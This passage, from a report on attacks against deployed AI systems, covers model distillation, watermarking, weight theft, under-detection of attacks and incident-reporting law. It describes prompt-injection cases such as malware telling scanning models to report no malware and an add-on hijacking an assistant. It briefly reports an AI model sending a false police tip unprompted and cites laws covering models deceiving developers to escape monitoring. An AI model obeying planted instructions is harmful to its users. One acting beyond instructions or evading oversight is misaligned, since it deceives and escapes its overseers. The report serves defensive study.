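The companies have since reported better defences. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. OpenAI ran these attacks itself, so it could count the ones that worked. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the data harvested by real attackers by around 90 to 99%. This is harder to establish, because if some distillers had found a way to pass as ordinary customers, Anthropic would stop counting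 their traffic and the amount harvested would appear to fall.

Some copying bypasses the provider's monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies buying logs of other people's conversations, held through legitimate accounts. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude transcripts from data vendors, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. When a customer sells old conversations, the provider sees only the customer's original requests, which may have been honest.

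### What a smaller provider would see

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, warned that attackers may next target smaller companies' custom AI tools (TechBriefly, *Google Gemini targeted by massive distillation attack to clone AI logic*, 2026). Google advises any company that sells access to a model to monitor for extraction, and cites a model tuned for financial analysis as an example of a likely target.

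The owner in case C could use some of the signals Anthropic used. It has billing records, sign-up details and internet addresses, and might notice that several accounts share a card. In a narrow market, it may also know every competitor by name, which makes it easier to decide whom to suspect. But if the competitor opens 50 accounts under different names and sends 40 applications a day from each, every account will behave like a small lender, and the competitor will have 180,000 answers after 90 days.

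The inputs to a credit model also reveal less about an attack than the inputs to Gemini do. Google had an oddly worded instruction to examine, whereas the owner in case C receives rows of incomes, ages and loan amounts. The owner cannot ask another AI company whether the same accounts have appeared there. If the owner sells through a cloud marketplace or a reseller, the intermediary may know more about the customers than the owner does. Detection also requires someone to look for attacks, which the interview studies from 2020 and 2023 found was rare.

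The 2026 disclosures come from the companies best placed to detect extraction, which had dedicated investigators and enormous amounts of traffic to compare. MiniMax's campaign still reached 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic considered it unusual to have caught the campaign before MiniMax released the resulting model.

### Marking a model so that a copy gives itself away

An owner that misses the queries may still be able to recognise the copy by a watermark, a deliberate oddity planted so that a copy will inherit it. *DAWN* (Szyller, Atli and colleagues, 2021) proposes changing the answers to a small share of queries, under 0.5%, and keeping a record of them. If the competitor in case C sends 100,000 applications, up to 500 of the answers could be deliberately wrong. The owner can later send the same 500 applications to a suspect model. A model trained on the wrong answers should repeat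 many of them, while an independent model should rarely do so.

Honest customers would also get some of the wrong answers. A provider might accept that in a service that tags holiday photographs, but would be unlikely to accept it in one that decides on loans.

Fingerprinting avoids this drawback because it doesn't change the model or its answers. The owner looks for inputs on which its model behaves unusually, such as applications it only just rejects, and checks whether the suspect model behaves the same way. However, two companies with similar data may independently build models with similar quirks. An owner who checked 1,000 innocent companies, using a test that wrongly matched only 1% of independent models, would still accuse about ten of them.

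An owner could also make a false accusation of theft. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a dishonest accuser can find inputs that mislead many unrelated models in the same way and then present them as proof of copying. It recommends that accusers commit to their evidence in a way others can check, so that they cannot choose it to fit the suspect.

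A trace of one language model may pass through several companies' models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its model Inkling. If Kimi had acquired traits from Claude, Inkling might show them too, even if Thinking Machines had never prompted Claude. AI-written text is also common on the web, so a model may learn another model's phrases just from training on web text.

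Both methods need a suspect model to test. If the competitor uses its copy only in-house, to decide on its own loans, the owner will probably never be able to test it.

### Whether distillation is theft

Much of this could reasonably be called breach of contract or ordinary competition. Anthropic itself calls distillation a common and legitimate training method, and AI companies routinely use it on their own models. The accused companies' alleged wrongdoing was ignoring the terms of service and using fake accounts. LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that ordinary answers qualify as trade secrets, since anyone with an account can obtain them. Tom's Hardware says the companies complaining could themselves be accused of training on pirated books and scraped articles.

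The argument is weaker when attackers try to obtain something that no customer is allowed to see. LawAI thinks the legal position would be different if distillers obtained a model's full private reasoning, and OpenAI's September disclosure describes an attempt to obtain it. The argument is weakened less when attackers use thousands of accounts to learn more than one customer could.

NIST treats model extraction as an attack on confidentiality, but Google Threat Intelligence Group calls it intellectual property theft and says it does not typically threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services. A security team that took Google's view might pass case C to the legal department without recording it in the incident log, so it would not be counted as a security incident.

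### Copying the weights

Weight theft should be easier to detect than model extraction, because the intruder has to get into the network, find the weight file and move it out. These steps can leave an unusual login, a record of who opened the file and a large outbound transfer.

Theft of the largest models is easier to detect because of their size. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about 19 minutes at full speed, which should stand out on a server that normally sends short text answers. Anthropic announced in 2025 that, for this reason, it was limiting the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold its model weights.

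An intruder could send the same file over 90 days at about 1.6 gigabytes a day, or 0.4 gigabytes a day after compressing the parameters to half a byte each. Encryption would hide the contents. Most models are far smaller, and a bank's fraud model may fit in an email attachment.

Theft of a model's weights is hard to spot in access logs because legitimate access is far more common. Every server that runs the model has to load the weights, and engineers copy them for testing, backup and further training. If an intruder uses an engineer's stolen account, one more copy may look like routine work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing staff and exploiting unknown software flaws. It recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing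 the number of people with access. Both measures would make theft harder and leave fewer legitimate copies that could mask it.

Known leaks mostly came to light because somebody published the weights, which a spy or a competitor would not have done. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and about a week later the weights were circulating on the internet forum 4chan. The person responsible would presumably have looked like any other approved researcher in the download records. In January 2024, a language model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the leaked version was watermarked.

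The best-documented insider case concerns AI trade secrets rather than weights. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files, many about the chips and software that Google uses to train its models. A jury convicted him in January 2026. According to the indictment, he pasted material from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google searched his network history only after learning, in December 2023, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then found the uploads, which had begun in May 2022.

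## Whether few known cases mean few attacks

Few attacks on working AI systems have been documented. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected incidents and counted 32 in total. Published accounts often left out so much about the company and its AI system that the researchers could not properly investigate the attackers' motives.

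The small number of known cases could mean that most attacks go unseen or unreported. It could also mean that attackers rarely attack models because they have easier ways to get what they want.

### The two explanations

The argument that attacks are common but hidden goes like this:

1. Many people have something to gain from attacking AI systems, and some attacks cost very little.
2. Victims usually fail to notice an attack or mistake it for an ordinary error.
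3. Victims who do recognise an attack seldom publish it.

The argument that attacks are rare starts from the attacker's choices:

1. Most attackers want money, data or access, and do not care how they get it.
2. Phishing, stolen passwords and badly configured servers are cheaper and more reliable than manipulating a model.
3. Attackers know this and choose accordingly.

The first argument's claim about detection is easy to accept, since few companies monitor their models and the available detectors miss many attacks. But weak defences and a motive to attack do not show that anyone has attacked. The best evidence of actual attacks comes from companies that can monitor their own users unusually well. For example, Anthropic found fraudulent accounts copying its model, and ID.me counted attempts to fool its identity checks. These examples probably overstate what a typical company would find,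 because a company that looks for attacks and finds none has little reason to announce it.

Pustozerova and colleagues favour the second argument. They write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise (tampering with software or services the victim gets from others), and that nobody has yet used sophisticated attacks on models on a large scale. To support this, they cite the study of a commercial phishing detector and the collection of 32 incidents. Grosse and colleagues did find that many of the 32 incidents happened because organisations had neglected ordinary security and privacy practices.

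Both works depend on cases that somebody noticed, as do general breach statistics. According to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, phishing was again the most common way into the organisations that IBM studied. An investigator can find a phishing email in the mailbox, but a manipulated payment looks like any other payment. Statistics on the causes of known breaches therefore tend to overstate phishing and understate attacks on models, though nobody knows by how much.

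The second argument also applies better to some attackers than to others. A thief who wants customer records can phish an employee instead of injecting a prompt into the company's assistant, as in case E. The fraudster in case A has no easy substitute, because the bank's model examines every payment he makes. The competitor in case C has none either, because he wants the model's answers themselves, which he can buy. Easy alternatives are a good reason to expect few attacks when the model is one of many ways into a company, but not when attackers have to get past the model or want to steal the model itself.

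Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. For decades, spammers have evaded models by misspelling words to get past filters. Attacks in which someone calculates the best change to each input may still be very rare. Both explanations could therefore be right, one about crude attacks and the other about sophisticated ones.

### A survey of 139 practitioners

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked people who work with AI whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems or workflows. Of the 139 participants, 24 (17.3%) said yes, and eight of those had seen more than four.

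People are often more interested in the 17.3% than in what the participants then described. The researchers asked for a short account of each circumvention and sorted the replies.

| What the participants described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Ordinary attacks, such as botnets and hijacked computing power | 4 |
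| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five replies, or 3.6% of the sample, described attacks specific to machine learning. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. In two, self-driving vehicles misread images and planned dangerous routes, but the participants who reported these cases doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The other two were poisoning cases. One was vague, and in the other, a partner company's employees who labeled training data feared that automation would replace them and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

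Without the two doubtful vehicle cases, the figure falls to three participants, or about 2%. If all nine unclear replies were attacks on models, it rises to 14, or about 10%. This range may be too narrow, because some participants mentioned relevant events only when answering other questions. One had seen users try different comments to learn what set off a spam and abuse filter, then share the results. This sounds like evasion, but it was not among the five replies.

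The sample could be biased in either direction. The researchers first contacted people they knew, then messaged members of online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Such people may be more likely than most to recognise an attack. Nine people declined because they knew too little about the subject or thought it irrelevant to them, which could also have inflated the result. But one person declined for confidentiality reasons, and up to 35 participants were academics with no industry experience. Grosse and colleagues say that including academics may have led them to underestimate real attacks. Participants also reported what they had witnessed as individuals, so the percentages do not show how many organisations had been attacked.

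If attacks go unreported because people don't recognise them, survey participants who know about adversarial machine learning should report more of them. Forty participants claimed such knowledge, and their experience of circumventions did not differ significantly from that of the other 99 (*p* = 0.15, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time). This is slight evidence against the idea that attacks are common but unrecognised. However, knowledge doesn't help people detect attacks if their company keeps no logs, and with only 24 positive answers, some of them about botnets, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

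About half of the participants thought an attack on their AI systems within the next twelve months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely or very likely. Participants who dismissed poisoning gave various reasons, most often that outsiders could not access their training data. Some doubted that anyone would be motivated to try. These reasons are sensible, but the customer in case B might have given the first one too. The survey predates the spread of assistants that read email and use tools, and it did not cover prompt injection.

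### What HiddenLayer and IBM found

A more recent survey seems to show widespread uncertainty about breaches. In March, HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security software, published a survey of 250 IT and security leaders in which 31% did not know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the past twelve months. (The press release calls this "over a third".) The survey also found that 53% had withheld a breach report for fear of backlash, even though 85% supported mandatory disclosure.

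The 31% shows that some organisations can see little of what happens to their systems, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they missed, because an organisation that nobody attacked could also answer "don't know". And if a company does not monitor its models, a confident "no" from its security chief may be less accurate than "don't know".

HiddenLayer also counts a wide range of incidents as AI breaches. The source respondents cited most often, at 35%, was malware hidden in public collections of models and code. Downloading an infected model file may let an attacker into the company's network, just as opening an infected spreadsheet might. This is serious, but it does not mean anyone fooled, poisoned or copied the company's own model. A respondent could therefore report an AI breach without having experienced any of cases A to E.

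HiddenLayer sells products that monitor models and detect attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the results. This is a reason to want more detail about the survey than the company has given, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. The release does not make clear whether the 53% is a share of all respondents or only of those who had a breach to report. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the web page for the full report, credits "500+ security professionals" rather than 250 and does not explain the difference.

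IBM's annual study of data breaches has a larger sample. For the 2026 edition, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected data from 602 organisations around the world that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of them had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, compared with 13% in the previous edition, IBM (2025).

Every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach, so the 20% does not apply to organisations in general. If one in ten organisations had a breach in a given year, for example, 20% of those would be 2% of all organisations. The sample also leaves out any organisation whose only incident went unnoticed. A bank that lost money to the fraudster in case A but never connected the losses would have no breach to report to IBM.

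IBM attributes 27% of the AI breaches to compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins, and another 27% to badly configured cloud services. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of the breaches came from weaknesses in the affected companies' wider systems rather than from flaws in the models. This fits the view that attackers take the easiest route, even when the breach reaches an AI system.

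But some organisations in the study recognised attacks on the model itself. According to IBM, the most expensive type was model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, at an average of $6.07 million. Prompt injection was second, at $5.89 million. IBM does not give the number of organisations that reported each type in its summaries, so a few very costly cases could account for either average.

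The study is still good evidence that the public record is incomplete. More than 20% of the 602 organisations is over 120 cases from one sample in roughly one year, while Grosse and colleagues found 32 incidents in total. The two numbers are not directly comparable because IBM's category is much broader. But even if only a quarter of IBM's cases were attacks on models in the narrower sense, that would be about 30, about as many as Grosse and colleagues found. The victims knew about those attacks but did not disclose them publicly, so better detectors would not have added them to the record.

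The rise from 13% to over 20% is harder to interpret. Attackers may have become more interested in AI, but companies also put more AI systems into use, and their staff may have become better at recognising an AI breach. The two surveys also differ on how many organisations were unsure whether anyone had compromised their AI. In IBM's 2025 study it was 8%, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*, about a quarter of HiddenLayer's figure. The organisations in IBM's study had all just dealt with a breach, and may have learned more about their systems from it.

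### What the databases count

Public databases range from a few dozen to many thousands of entries. The next table is based on a July 2026 comparison by Bieringer and colleagues.

| Database | Entries | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 | Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and failures with no attacker |
| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Security flaws that registered users submit |
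| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and failures with no attacker |
| Grosse and colleagues' collection | 32 | AI security incidents, some reported anonymously |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Real attacks and demonstrations by researchers |

Neither the high counts at the top of this table nor the low ones at the bottom show how common attacks are. Most of the OECD's entries could concern biased decisions or deepfakes, and a flaw listed on Huntr may never have been used in an attack. The collection of 32 includes only what researchers could find or persuade people to tell them.

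The ATLAS figure is also out of date. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) already listed 33 case studies in September 2025, and MITRE's case numbers had passed 50 by the end of March 2026. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, attribute much of the growth to MITRE's switch to monthly updates and to a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, that helped produce more than 20 new case studies. Some cases were also added long after the event. One demonstration from October 2024 did not enter the collection until January 2026. The increase therefore reflects how many people were writing up cases, and may have little to do with the number of attacks.

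MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the ATLAS website, labels each case study as an "Incident" (by real attackers) or an "Exercise" (by researchers). Of the 13 case studies numbered 42 to 54, which MITRE added between December 2025 and March 2026, eight are exercises and five are incidents.

Two of the five incidents are attacks made with AI. In one, malware used an OpenAI service to receive its commands, and in the other, malware attributed to Russian state hackers used a language model to write commands on infected computers. That leaves three attacks on AI systems by real adversaries:

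- Skynet, a malware prototype, contained a sentence telling any language model that examined it to report that it had found no malware. The security firm Check Point tried this on several models, and it did not work.
- In July 2025, somebody added code to Amazon Q, a programming assistant, that would have started an AI agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version, but an error in the code kept it from running.
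- An impostor published a tool that let AI agents send email through a service called Postmark. Once the tool had become popular, the impostor released a version that secretly copied every email to an outside address.

Only the Postmark attack succeeded, and the attacker did it by changing ordinary software that agents used, not by manipulating a model. Skynet is the only one of the 13 cases in which a real adversary wrote an input to manipulate someone else's model. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the view that real attackers rely on easier methods.

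In all three cases, though, outsiders could examine the attacker's work without the victim's help. A user uploaded Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. The Amazon Q code was in a public repository, and the Postmark tool was in a public package registry. By contrast, the email in case E would be in one company's mailbox, and the payments in case A would be in one bank's records. Attacks like these could enter ATLAS only if the victim noticed them and agreed to disclose them.

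### Why the number of cases cannot decide

Very different numbers of attacks can produce the same public record. For example, if attackers carried out 1,000 attacks a year and victims noticed only a few, the record could look the same as if there were 50 attacks and victims noticed and disclosed a larger share of them.

| | Many hidden attacks | Few attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 50 |
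| Noticed | 100 (10%) | 25 (50%) |
| Recognised as attacks | 50 (50%) | 12.5 (50%) |
| Published | 2.5 (5%) | 2.5 (20%) |

Both situations produce an average of 2.5 public cases a year. To estimate the number of attacks, a researcher would have to divide the number of public cases by the share of attacks that become public. That share is 0.25% in the first situation and 5% in the second, but nobody has measured it for real attacks.

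Trends in public cases are no more reliable. If attacks in the first situation fell from 1,000 to 500 while the share of recognised attacks that victims published rose from 5% to 20%, the number of public cases would double from 2.5 to 5. Someone following the news would think attacks were increasing. Small counts also vary by chance. If cases arise independently at an average of 2.5 a year, about one year in twelve will have none and about one in nine will have five or more.

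A confidential survey would do better, because it could count attacks that victims had recognised but not published. It would find 50 in the first situation and 12.5 in the second. But even if everyone answered honestly, this fourfold difference would understate the real twentyfold difference, because the survey would miss attacks that the victims did not know about.

### What a quiet year proves

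A single company can ask a narrower question, which is whether its own lack of alarms means that nobody attacked it. Let *q* be the probability of an attack during the year, as the company judged it beforehand, and *d* the chance that its detector catches an attack. If the year passes without a confirmed alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that there was an attack:

*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

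Suppose the company starts with a 30% probability that it was attacked during the year, and it detected no attacks. If its detector catches 10% of attacks, the probability falls only to 0.27 / 0.97, or about 28%, so the company has learned almost nothing. If the detector catches 90%, the probability falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%, and the company can be fairly confident that it wasn't attacked.

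This assumes that an attacked company suffers one attack in the year. If it suffered ten, and the weak detector had a separate 10% chance of catching each, a year without an alarm would lower the probability to about 13%. But an attacker who has found a trick the detector can't catch will probably use it again. Ten uses of the same trick might be hardly more likely to set off an alarm than one.

A year in which none of 100 companies detected an attack would be fairly strong evidence that attacks were rare, even though a single company's quiet year is nearly worthless as evidence. If each company had a 30% chance of being attacked during the year and a detector that caught 10% of attacks, about three of them should detect a real attack, and the chance that none did would be only about 5%. With the same detectors but a 1% chance of attack at each company, the chance that none detected an attack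 would be about 90%.

Using this evidence requires knowing that all 100 companies had been monitoring their models, how good their detectors were, and that the companies had disclosed every alarm. A public record with few cases doesn't provide any of this information.

### Studies that could separate the explanations

The missing quantities are how often attacks occur and what share of them victims detect. Different studies could estimate each.

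A company can measure how many attacks it detects by attacking itself. Testers send manipulated payments or emails with hidden instructions, without warning the people who monitor the system, and count how many the monitors catch. If the security team caught 10 of 100 planted attacks and found four real ones in the same year, it could roughly estimate that 40 real attacks took place. The estimate is very uncertain. With 100 tests, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, which would put the number of real attacks between about 20 and 80. The estimate also assumes that real attacks are as easy to detect as planted ones. If criminals know tricks that the testers don't, it will be too low.

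Such tests are becoming easier to run. According to Cunningham and Dotter, MITRE's project has written instructions and code for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injections against company chatbots, and plans to release the code publicly.

One exercise in ATLAS came close to a planted test on the public. In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded an add-on for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant now called OpenClaw. The add-on contained an injected instruction that made the assistant contact O'Reilly's server, and he used the access to warn the users. MITRE reports that 16 users downloaded and ran the add-on within eight hours, which shows that the attack could reach people quickly. To measure detection as well, O'Reilly would have had to withhold the warning and count how many users noticed the attack on their own, which would have been hard to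 justify.

Planted attacks can't show how often real attacks happen. If a team misses 90% of the planted attacks, it could be missing many real ones too, or there could be no real ones. Honeypots, which are decoy systems with no legitimate users, address this question by attracting and recording real attacks. For example, researchers could give an assistant a mailbox, fill its database with invented customers, and publish the address on a website. Nobody would have an honest reason to email the assistant instructions to send out customer records. Few harmless messages would arrive to cause false alarms, and the count wouldn't depend on victims disclosing attacks.

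However, a honeypot attracts people who attack whatever they find. Someone who wants to get a payment past a particular bank's model has no reason to attack a decoy, and a competitor won't pay to copy a worthless model. Few attacks on a honeypot would be evidence against widespread, indiscriminate prompt injection, but not much evidence about targeted attacks. A clever attacker might also recognise the decoy and leave.

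Researchers can also search old records for attacks, using methods that nobody knew about at the time. OpenAI did something like this in July 2026, when it started with a batch of suspicious requests and found related prompts from many more users. An outside auditor could do the same for a group of companies and publish only the totals, which might persuade companies that don't want their names in a database to take part.

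The audit would have to include inputs that raised no alarm, since any missed attacks would be among them. Checking such inputs at random is inefficient. If an auditor examined 10,000 random inputs and found no attacks, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. For a service that receives a million inputs a day, that would be up to 300 attacks a day.

Starting with the known failures would be better. The bank in case A could take payments that customers later disputed and check whether linked accounts had made a series of small, slightly different payments beforehand. Such a series would suggest that someone had been testing the fraud model. The search would still miss a fraudster who had practised on a copy of the model.

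## What the law requires organisations to report

A company that recognises an attack on its model may have no legal duty to tell anyone. Most reporting duties depend on the consequences of an attack rather than the compromise of the model itself. These consequences include exposed personal data, a loss that matters to investors, a disrupted service or physical harm.

An attack on an AI model can easily count as an incident under reporting rules without being reportable. Many rules define an incident broadly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, counts any unauthorised occurrence on a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information on them. A stolen or poisoned model fits that definition quite well. But the company has to report the incident only if it is serious enough, and most rules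 measure seriousness by consequences.

### General rules on breaches and cyber incidents

The next table lists the main rules that apply whether or not AI is involved. NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services such as energy, transport and health. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, applies to EU financial firms, and the Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of software and connected devices. CIRCIA is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act.

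| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the organisation becomes aware of it | Data protection authority, and affected people if the risk is high | Usually nothing |
| State breach laws (US) | Exposure of certain types of personal data | Varies; 30 days in California | Affected people and, in many states, a state authority | Notices, in some states |
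| SEC rule (US) | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Investors | A public filing |
| NIS2 (EU) | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | National authority or incident response team | Usually nothing |
| DORA (EU) | A major IT incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware | Financial supervisor | Usually nothing |
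| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | An exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident that affects a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report later | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Manufacturers must inform affected users |
| CIRCIA (US, not yet in force) | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Nothing |

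Under the GDPR, the cause of a breach does not affect whether it is reportable, so Case E qualifies whether a hacker, a careless employee or a hidden instruction caused the leak. The company must describe the nature of the breach, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and its response. It could probably meet this requirement by reporting that an automated system had sent customer records to the wrong address, so even when a company reports an attack on AI, the regulator may not record it as one.

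The GDPR may also apply to stolen weights. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If outsiders could extract customers' details from a model, a thief who copies it may have taken personal data. The company would have to assess this for each model, which can be difficult within the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting the reporting duty to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

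All 50 US states have breach notification laws, but they cover only certain types of personal information, as CNA explained in September 2026. A name combined with a Social Security number is a typical trigger. If the assistant in case E leaked only names and purchase histories, the company might have to report the leak in Europe but not in most US states. Federal rules add duties for particular industries. For instance, defence contractors with security clearance must report cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

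The SEC's rule produces a public record, but the deadline for filing starts only when the company decides that the incident is material. If a company discovered a theft on Monday 2 November 2026 and decided two weeks later that it was material, the filing would be due on 20 November, 18 days after the discovery. The company can take time to investigate, but it may not delay its decision unreasonably. The filing must cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but it can omit technical details that would hinder the response. A company could therefore disclose the theft of "proprietary technology" without mentioning a model. The rule applies only to public companies, which excludes many AI developers.

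NIS2 makes an exception to the usual focus on consequences. For cloud providers and several other digital services, an EU implementing regulation treats an incident as significant if it has caused or could cause the theft of the company's trade secrets. If someone stole the weights of a cloud provider's own secret model, the provider would therefore have to send a warning within 24 hours, even if nobody had used the weights. It is less clear whether a firm that only sells access to a model counts as a cloud provider.

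Under DORA's more detailed test for banks, a major incident must affect critical services. It must also involve either a malicious break-in that could lead to data loss or at least two other effects from a list, such as costs above €100,000 or consequences in more than one member state. In case A, the bank would first have to accept that a misleading payment had compromised the security of its systems. It might reasonably call the loss ordinary fraud instead, even if it exceeded €100,000.

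The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering prompt injection itself. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability once they have reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it, even if the attack caused no serious harm. If criminals used a flaw like EchoLeak to take data through an assistant that customers had installed, the manufacturer would have 24 hours to send its first warning. But the Act generally doesn't cover services that run entirely online, and manufacturers don't have to report a flaw that only researchers have demonstrated.

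### CIRCIA's unfinished rule

CIRCIA could become the broadest of the US rules. Congress passed it in 2022, and CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024. According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. The agency missed its September 2026 target for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 11 November and that the final terms and effective date were unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

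National Law Review describes several ways an incident can be substantial, including a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, serious effects on safety, and significant disruption. An organisation that treated the theft of model weights as a substantial loss of confidentiality could therefore have to report it before anyone suffered further harm. The rule would be less likely to cover case C, where the competitor received only answers that the company had agreed to sell. The public would not see the reports in either case, because the statute exempts them from freedom of information requests.

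### When the deadline starts

None of these deadlines applies to an attack that nobody has noticed, so the bank in case A has no deadline to meet if it never recognises the fraudster. The GDPR's 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of a breach, and CIRCIA's will start when it reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

Much of the delay in reporting an incident can come before the organisation detects it, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. The model acted without instructions, and no attack was involved. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic detected the tip. A 72-hour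 deadline counted from detection would have shortened the delay by at most a few days.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has its own reporting duties, but these also rely mainly on harm. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
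- a breach of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents to the authority that supervises the market where the incident happened. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider is normally the company that developed the system, but a lender that trains a credit model for its own use, as in case B, is also a provider.

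Article 73 would not require the bank in case A to report even a large loss. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but expressly excludes those used to detect financial fraud. An assistant that answers mail, as in case E, is not normally high-risk either, so Article 73 would not apply to the leak, though it might well meet the definition of a serious incident because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

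The 2026 Omnibus amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Article 73 itself still applies from 2 August 2026. On the most natural reading, it is in force but binds no providers until the postponed rules apply. Even on a stricter reading, providers do not yet have to keep the logs or set up the reporting procedures they would need to comply. The lender in case B would therefore have little reason to expect an Article 73 duty before 2 December 2027.

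Article 55 covers the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Pustozerova and colleagues call the code's Commitment 9 the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting.

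The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, expressly including theft of its weights. It allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category goes further than Article 3(49), which doesn't mention stolen weights. A developer that signed the code would therefore have to report a serious theft of weights even if nobody had yet used them to cause harm. The report goes to the AI Office, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect it.

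A developer that has not signed the code must still comply with Article 55, but it could argue that a theft without further harm is not a serious incident. The code has no separate category for evasion or for extraction through ordinary queries. A successful prompt injection might count as a serious cybersecurity breach if it did enough damage, but the code sets no threshold.

### California, New York and Illinois

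Three US states have passed laws that require developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents". They are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define the term identically. The definition has four categories:

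1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

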